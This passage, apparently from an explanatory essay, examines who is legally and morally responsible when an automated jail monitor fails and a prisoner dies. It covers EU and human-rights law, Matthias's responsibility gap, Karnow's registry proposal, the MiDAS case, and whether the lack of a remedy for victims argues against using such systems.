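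It also does not cover the institution, unless the institution made the product. The family would need national law to sue a European prison that had only bought the monitor, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed companion directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. They could turn to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew *or ought to have known* of a real and immediate risk to the person. A prison that should have noticed the monitor's faults could therefore be responsible, even though an American officer who did not notice them would not be. The state must also investigate a death in custody effectively, so it could not rely on the checker's report alone.

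### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes deeper than rules of evidence and immunity. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, and that to control it they must be able to predict its behaviour. Once a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

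The American lawyer Curtis Karnow raised a similar problem in 1996. In a passage that Brobst quotes, he thought the law would not blame nature for long when artificial intelligences caused damage, because programs, unlike tornadoes, are "at some level, human artifacts". He was particularly concerned about networks of programs that affect one another so much that nobody can trace a loss to a single cause, as might happen with the monitor and its checker. He suggested a registry to which developers could submit their programs for certification. The premiums they paid would compensate victims regardless of fault.

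The usual reply to Matthias is that people chose the machine, bought it and switched it on. Those choices alone don't make them responsible for every failure, just as a person who buys a car isn't to blame if the brakes fail without warning. The reply is much stronger when the buyer knows how often the machine fails. Although nobody at the jail could have predicted that the monitor would misread this blanket on this night, anyone who had read that it missed one emergency in ten could predict that it would miss some, and could decide whether to keep the rounds. That person is responsible for accepting the risk, though not for choosing the victim, as is a manager who puts too few officers on a night shift.

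A gap in responsibility could remain where nobody could reasonably have known the failure rate, for instance if a well-tested monitor suddenly changed after learning from new data. Even then, people decided whether to let the monitor continue learning while in use and whether to keep a second safeguard. If they took every sensible precaution, the death may be a misfortune for which nobody deserves blame, as some deaths in well-run hospitals are. The family can still receive compensation, since strict liability and insurance don't depend on blame.

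MiDAS is a poor example of Matthias's gap. It didn't learn anything, and its designers could have said exactly what would happen to someone who failed to return a questionnaire. Responsibility was hard to establish because it was spread over many people. The director said she had been unaware of any problems, the policy lawyer said others had ignored his advice, the head of collections had no part in deciding who had committed fraud, and the two companies said the agency was responsible. Responsibility can be spread this way without any software, and a human reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which he had little control. If the county had required the officer in the control room to click "confirmed" beside each green light, the man would still have died,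 although the family would have had someone to accuse.

### Rights without remedies

Suppose every claim fails. The officer knew nothing, the sheriff is immune, the danger was not obvious enough to make the county liable, and the manufacturer had warned against relying on the monitor. The county may still have had no right to run the jail this way. Immunity protects an official from paying damages but leaves open whether he broke the law, as it did in Michigan. It also doesn't prevent a court from ordering a change. The other prisoners on the wing, who now know about the blanket, could ask a judge to restore the rounds, and the sheriff could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. The family could not ask for this because they face no further danger. Using the monitor could therefore be unlawful from the day after the death, even though the family received nothing.

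In some cases, the remedy does help decide whether the state acted lawfully. Russell Palmer, whose cell search led the U.S. Supreme Court to deny prisoners Fourth Amendment protection in their cells, also complained that the officer had destroyed his property. The Court held that this did not violate due process, because the officer had acted without authority and Virginia law allowed Palmer to claim compensation afterwards. Without that remedy, the destruction could have been unconstitutional. But in the 2019 appeal in the Michigan litigation, the judges explained that compensation afterwards is not enough if the loss results from an established state procedure. Software installed to make an institution's decisions will nearly always be an established procedure, although a freak malfunction might not be. An institution that automates the loss of a prisoner's property or good time therefore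 can't make up for a missing hearing by offering to pay for mistakes.

In Europe, the Convention gives people a separate right to an effective remedy when they have an arguable claim that the state has violated their other rights. A state that offered the family no way to obtain an answer or compensation could breach that right even if its use of the monitor was otherwise lawful. The state would then have to provide a remedy, but it might not have to remove the monitor.

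The lack of a remedy is still a serious defect, partly because an institution that never pays for its machine's mistakes has less reason to correct them, but it is a weak reason to ban the machine. Suppose a jail with night rounds has four preventable deaths in ten years, and each family can sue a careless officer. With the monitor, there are two deaths in the same period, and neither family can sue anyone. Going back to the rounds would restore the right to sue, but two more people would die every ten years. The county could instead keep the monitor and promise to compensate families without requiring proof of fault, or require the supplier to insure against missed emergencies through something like Karnow's registry.
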